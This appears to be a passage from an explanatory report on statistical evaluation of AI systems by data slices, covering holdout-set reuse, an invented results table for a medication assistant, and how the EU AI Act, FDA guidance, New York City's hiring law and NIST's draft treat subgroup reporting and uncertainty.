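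In the test with written questions, the three largest gaps in the discovery set shrank by 10 to 19 points in the holdout set, while the three smaller ones grew. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, one gap shrank even more. Of 34 properties, 20 had a gap of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one stood out from the decoys. Questions with this property, a high density of names and similar phrases, had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the discovery set, but the gap was only 5 points in the holdout set.

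Evaluators should therefore never publish the gap from the discovery set as an estimate. The gap from the holdout set is much better, but it is still somewhat too high on average if they report only the slices whose holdout gap passed a minimum. They can avoid this by publishing the holdout gap for every slice they checked.

### Using up a holdout set

A holdout set gives an unbiased estimate the first time it is used. If evaluators adjust a slice based on the result and check it on the same set again, they begin to fit the slice to chance variation in that set.

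Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) with data that contained no pattern. They gave 20,000 cases 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, then put half the cases in a holdout set. An imaginary analyst kept only the attributes that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The holdout set could no longer provide a fair test because the analyst had already used it to choose the classifier's attributes.

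Dwork and colleagues propose a "reusable holdout", in which the analyst can query the holdout set only through a program. If a result from the discovery data roughly agrees with the holdout set, the program confirms this and reveals nothing more. If they disagree, it gives the holdout result with random noise added, and after a set number of disagreements it stops answering. In the experiment this prevented the false result, though with settings less strict than their mathematical guarantee requires. The method needs a lot of data, and a slice with a few dozen holdout cases is too small to tolerate the added noise.

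Most evaluators will find it simpler to divide the holdout cases into several batches, use each batch once, and record who looked at it and when. Public benchmarks are poor holdout sets because developers have usually been looking at the results for years.

Bi and colleagues note that selection can affect a conclusion even when the final test uses an independent sample, because the claim may have been picked from many. An evaluator who tests 40 discovered slices on the holdout set therefore still has to correct for all 40 tests.

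### Turning a discovered slice into a planned one

Suppose the health service searches the records of its medication assistant and finds unsafe answers in 5 of 40 conversations (12.5%) about medicated skin patches. In one, the assistant told someone to put on a new painkiller patch without telling them to remove the old one, and wearing both can cause an overdose. The service adds the risk to its map and plans a proper test.

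*EvalRx* (2026), a system in which language models diagnose other models' failures, has a useful format for this step. Before the check, it freezes each explanation as a "contract" with five parts. The service could fill them in like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suspected mechanism | The assistant treats a patch like a tablet |
| Rule that defines the slice | The user says that the medicine is a patch |
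| Expected direction | More unsafe answers than for tablets |
| Test and smallest effect | One-sided 95% bounds, against a limit of 1% unsafe answers |
| Evidence required | 300 new conversations, none of them from the search |

The rule has to be clear enough for two people to sort the same conversations the same way. The new conversations should be a fair sample of questions about patches, including easy ones. If the service collected only questions that resembled the five failures, it would measure how often the assistant fails only on questions like those. The service should also exclude from the test any conversation that developers use to repair the assistant.

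If 9 of the 300 new answers are unsafe, the failure rate is 3%, about a quarter of the rate found in the search. The lower bound is 1.6%, so the slice still breaches the limit. The service then makes it a planned slice and tests it in every later evaluation.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, need a different approach because each test can be long and expensive. *ProbeAgent* (2026) starts from one failure and builds at least three "sibling" tasks, in which the same error could occur but the details differ. If the error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, the method attributes it to the agent's general behaviour. If it never recurs, the method treats it as specific to the original task. With only three siblings, an error that recurs in half of all such tasks has a one in eight chance of appearing in none of them.

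### Acting before confirmation

A pharmacist has read the answer about the patch, so no statistical test is needed to confirm that the assistant gave dangerous advice. It is still uncertain how often this happens and whether it is limited to patches. The service can act on the known error while it investigates those questions.

How much evidence it needs depends on what the action costs if the pattern turns out to be false. A precaution is worthwhile when

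probability that the pattern is real > cost of a needless precaution/harm that the precaution would prevent.

If the service judges the nuisance of sending all questions about patches to a pharmacist for a month to be a twentieth as bad as leaving a real fault in place, it should send them once the probability of a real fault is above 5%. Even when working from a random sample of mistakes, the students in the study by Johnson and colleagues were right 35% of the time. They were judging photographs, so the figure is only a rough guide, but when a dangerous answer has been verified and has a plausible cause, the probability is surely above 5%.

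However, the service should wait for the 300 new conversations before it retrains the assistant, removes the feature permanently or tells the public that the assistant is unsafe for people who use patches. Retraining based on a wrong explanation can damage answers that were safe before. If the search had suggested only that the assistant refers too many people with harmless questions about patches, the service could wait for the test before doing anything.

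Precautions also need an end date. If the service restricts every slice that a search finds and never tests those slices, after a year the assistant will refuse many questions it could have answered safely.

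## How should slice results be published, and what do current rules and reports require?

The health service now has results for its planned slices, some with too few cases to support a conclusion, and a few suspicious patterns from its search. If it publishes only some of these, readers can't tell whether it picked the flattering ones. The best protection is to draft the results table before the test, leaving only the results blank. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration similarly, with evaluators documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and the draft report before they start work on the model.

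### A specimen results table

This invented example is for a first version of the medication assistant that works in English, Polish and Somali. The limits come from the service's list of slices, and the bounds are one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bounds.

| Planned slice | Reason for inclusion | Cases tested (planned) | Failures | Bounds on the failure rate | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
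| Possible overdose | User may delay emergency care | 700 (700) | 0 | 0% to 0.43% | 0.5% | Meets |
| Child's dose | Depends on weight and syrup strength | 500 (500) | 1 | 0.01% to 0.95% | 1% | Meets |
| Child's dose, not in English | Errors in units are hard for parents to catch | 120 (500) | 0 | 0% to 2.5% | 1% | Undetermined |
| Second medicine mentioned late | Model may stick to its first answer | 500 (500) | 12 | 1.4% to 3.9% | 1% | Breaches |
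| Polish | Less medical text in training | 500 (500) | 0 | 0% to 0.60% | 1% | Meets |
| Somali | Less medical text in training | 500 (500) | 2 | 0.07% to 1.3% | 1% | Undetermined |
| Dictated question | Recogniser may confuse names | 400 (400) | 3 | 0.2% to 1.9% | 2% | Meets |
| Medicine in everyday words | Many tablets look alike | 400 (400) | 5 | 0.5% to 2.6% | 2% | Undetermined |
| Harmless question | Model may be too cautious | 400 (400) | 20 | 3.3% to 7.2% | 10% | Meets |

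Departures from the plan:

- Translators delivered only 120 of the 500 conversations about children's doses in Polish and Somali. The service knew this before it ran the test.
- The grading script counted "ask a pharmacist if you are unsure" as a needless referral. The service corrected the script after it had seen the results and regraded every slice. Failures on harmless questions fell from 31 to 20, and the verdict changed from undetermined to "meets". No other count changed.

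Exploratory findings, which support no conclusion yet:

| Possible weak spot | Evidence | How the service found it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose given as part of a tablet | 4 failures in 25 | Worst of 180 groups searched | Test 300 new conversations |
| Medicine meant for a pet | 3 complaints | Users reported it | Add to the risk map and draw a random sample |

A press release could truthfully say that the assistant met its limits in five areas, including overdoses and children's doses. The full table shows that it also missed dangerous combinations more often than allowed, and that the results for three other slices are inconclusive. Readers can compare the table with the dated plan to see whether the service dropped any slices, and which slices included fewer cases than planned.

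The exploratory table has no confidence intervals or failure rates because the search selected the first entry based on its results, and the second entry comes from complaints.

Few members of the public will read a table with seven columns. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 technical and policy specialists about how they use evaluation results. The policy specialists wanted clear takeaways because they have little time for technical detail. The researchers' website therefore shows a plain-language summary of the records by default, with the full settings available to those who want them. The health service could do the same, as long as the summary mentions the breach and the undetermined slices.

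### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to provide some of this information for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. *Article 13* covers the instructions that a provider (the company responsible for the system) must give to deployers (the organisations that use it). "When appropriate", the instructions must include the system's performance for the specific people or groups it is meant to be used on.

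The same article also requires providers to state the expected level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. This duty is not qualified by "when appropriate", so a provider may find it harder to justify leaving out a weakness in poor light or street noise than a weakness for a particular age group.

The provider must also keep technical documentation. *Annex IV*, which the European Commission's AI Act site shows in its original version, lists the required contents. They include the system's accuracy for specific groups, the reasons why the metrics suit the system, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. A signed report shows when someone approved the results, but not whether the provider chose the slices before seeing them.

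Both texts leave the choice of groups to the provider, and neither mentions confidence intervals, so a provider could apparently comply by reporting 100% accuracy for a group of 12 people. The European standards that might settle such details are late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by the timeline's last update in October 2026, and it covers quality management.

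These duties do not apply yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

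The dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are still missing. But a system on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though the rule is stricter for systems meant for public authorities. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without published results for any group.

The Omnibus also removed an obstacle to measuring such results. Evaluators need data on people's ethnicity to compare ethnic groups, and European law restricts the use of that data. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias previously covered only high-risk systems, but now covers all AI systems and models where the use is strictly necessary.

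### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups as well as overall. It also recommends that they show the uncertainty of their estimates, for example with confidence intervals. Subgroups can be defined by conditions, such as the hospital or the type of scanner, as well as by characteristics of people.

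The manufacturer proposes the subgroups, but the FDA reviews the application and can ask for others before it allows the device on the market. This gives someone outside the company some influence over the list while there is still time to collect more data. But FDA guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can use another approach if that approach meets the underlying law.

### Hiring tools in New York City

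New York City leaves companies much less choice. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The city's rules require results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They leave out age and disability, so an employer can comply without learning whether its tool rejects older applicants more often.

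The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate/selection rate of the most-selected group.

If the tool gives only scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio.

The auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 applicants and selects 200 of 500 in the most-selected group (40%) but only 3 of 15 in another (20%). The smaller group is 1.5% of the data, so the auditor can omit its ratio. The summary must still give the auditor's reason for the omission and the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves (20% ÷ 40% = 0.5).

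The rules do not require confidence intervals, so readers can't tell from this ratio whether the tool disadvantages the group. For 3 people selected out of 15, Wilson's method gives a range of 7% to 45%, which includes the 40% rate of the most-selected group.

The 2% threshold is also a poor guide to which results are reliable. An auditor can omit the ratio for a group of 1,900 among 100,000 applicants, even though it would be quite precise, but has to calculate one for a group of 6 among 300. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a percentage, and an interval for every group would be better still, as with any small slice.

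Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. This gives them larger groups, but the average can hide bad results at one employer.

### NIST's draft and the international guidance

NIST has written voluntary guidance on the statistics of AI testing, in addition to its risk framework. Its draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models. The January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described the practices as preliminary and invited comments until 31 March.

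The results section of the NIST AI 800-2 draft asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty and qualify their claims. It also suggests that they "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Item-level results let readers form their own slices, provided that each item has a label such as its language. For example, if a company reports one average over 42 languages but also publishes labelled item-level results, readers can calculate the score for each language.

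The draft also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for factors such as the format of the prompt. For example, an interval of 0% to 0.6% for Polish accounts for chance in which conversations were sampled, but not for how the rate might change if the service rewrote the assistant's instructions.

The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 models and run each task five times, asked NIST to add repeated runs. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may fail on the same 30% of tasks in every run, or on different tasks each time. If it fails on the same tasks, it has a weak slice that developers can identify and fix, but an average over single runs looks the same either way. The researchers therefore want evaluators to report how much each task's results vary between runs.

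The international network published its guidance in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it is the network's first best-practice document and is mainly for outside evaluators who run existing tests. The guidance asks them to report results with standard errors or intervals. If an ability has several components, it asks them to measure these separately or make sure that one doesn't distort the result for another. For risk assessments, it mentions worst-case statistics as an alternative to the average.

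The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not say which groups or conditions evaluators should report, and it does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave, although many of the slices that matter for safety come from these tests.

One of its recommendations causes problems for small slices. Evaluators often adjust their prompts to get the best out of a model, and the guidance tells them to do this on separate data. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and keeping the rest for the final result. A slice with 60 items would then have only 12 to 18 left. Even with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be between 15% and 22%. The guidance calls this split a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters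 more. For a small slice, evaluators would do better to tune on other slices and save nearly all its items for the final test.

### What the civil-rights coalition asked for

Eighteen organisations led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) told NIST that its draft gave too little guidance on discrimination. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), they ask for stricter standards in areas such as housing, lending, employment and healthcare. Their requests include:

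- performance results for each legally protected group, such as those defined by race, sex, religion, disability or family status;
- tests for disparate treatment, which means that the system answers identical requests differently depending on the person's group;
- tests for disparate impact, which means that its results are worse for one group even if it treats everyone by the same rule;
- a record of whether the chosen benchmark is able to detect such differences.

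The last request deals with the choice of what to measure, a problem that no results table can solve. After testing whether language models steer home buyers towards different neighbourhoods according to race, NFHA concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure. A general knowledge test does not measure steering, even if its confidence intervals are perfect for every racial group. In the same project, people who checked the raw data found invented answers and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed.

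The coalition does not request confidence intervals or minimum sample sizes in its letter. If NIST adopted only the coalition's list, companies might publish many rows with only a handful of cases each. The coalition's proposals therefore work best together with the draft's advice on uncertainty.

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Who picks the groups? | Must evaluators report uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
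| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider | No |
| FDA draft guidance | No | The manufacturer, subject to review | Recommended |
| New York City's hiring law | Yes | The city | No |
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | No | The evaluator | Recommended |
| International network's guidance | No | The evaluator | Recommended |

Three voluntary documents recommend intervals, but neither of the two laws requires them. None of the five requires companies to publish a dated plan before the test.

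### What developers publish now

The broadest evidence comes from Reuel and colleagues, who combined public records of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where developers and outsiders both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' records contained about 17% of them on average.

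The benchmarks themselves were also sparsely documented. The median benchmark had 3 of the 28 fields the researchers looked for (10.7%). Almost every record had a score, but none linked to a preregistered plan.

These figures describe public databases and leaderboards, so they probably make reporting look somewhat worse than it is. A developer may state a setting in a long PDF that never reaches the database, and evaluators may have written a plan that isn't linked. But a reader who relies on the public record cannot check whether evaluators chose their slices in advance.

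Outsiders rarely check the scores either. Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of these. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold is the same for large and small tests.

A headline such as "99.4% on MATH" may refer to one part of a mathematics benchmark, scored in one particular way. The project therefore also links each score to its benchmark family, the exact benchmark, the part of it and the metric, so readers can see when a company reports the score on its best part under the name of the whole benchmark.

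System cards, the long reports that developers publish with new models, are more detailed but uneven. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a margin of ±14 points for its 60% result on multi-turn conversations about self-harm. If that is an ordinary 95% interval, it corresponds to about 47 independent conversations, so a reader can tell that the test was small.

The same card gives only an average score over 42 languages. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5, an older model, lists separate scores for more than a dozen languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but without intervals. The missing intervals matter little because the test has about 14,000 questions, so the margin of error at 80% accuracy would be about 0.7 points. Omitting the scores for individual languages is more serious, since a reader can estimate a margin from the number of questions but can't recover 42 scores from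 their average.

When a public test supplies the list of languages, a developer can't easily pick the ones where its model does best. But the list reflects which translations exist, not where a wrong answer would do the most harm. A developer that expects people to ask its model for medical advice in Somali would still have to explain why it did or didn't test that use.
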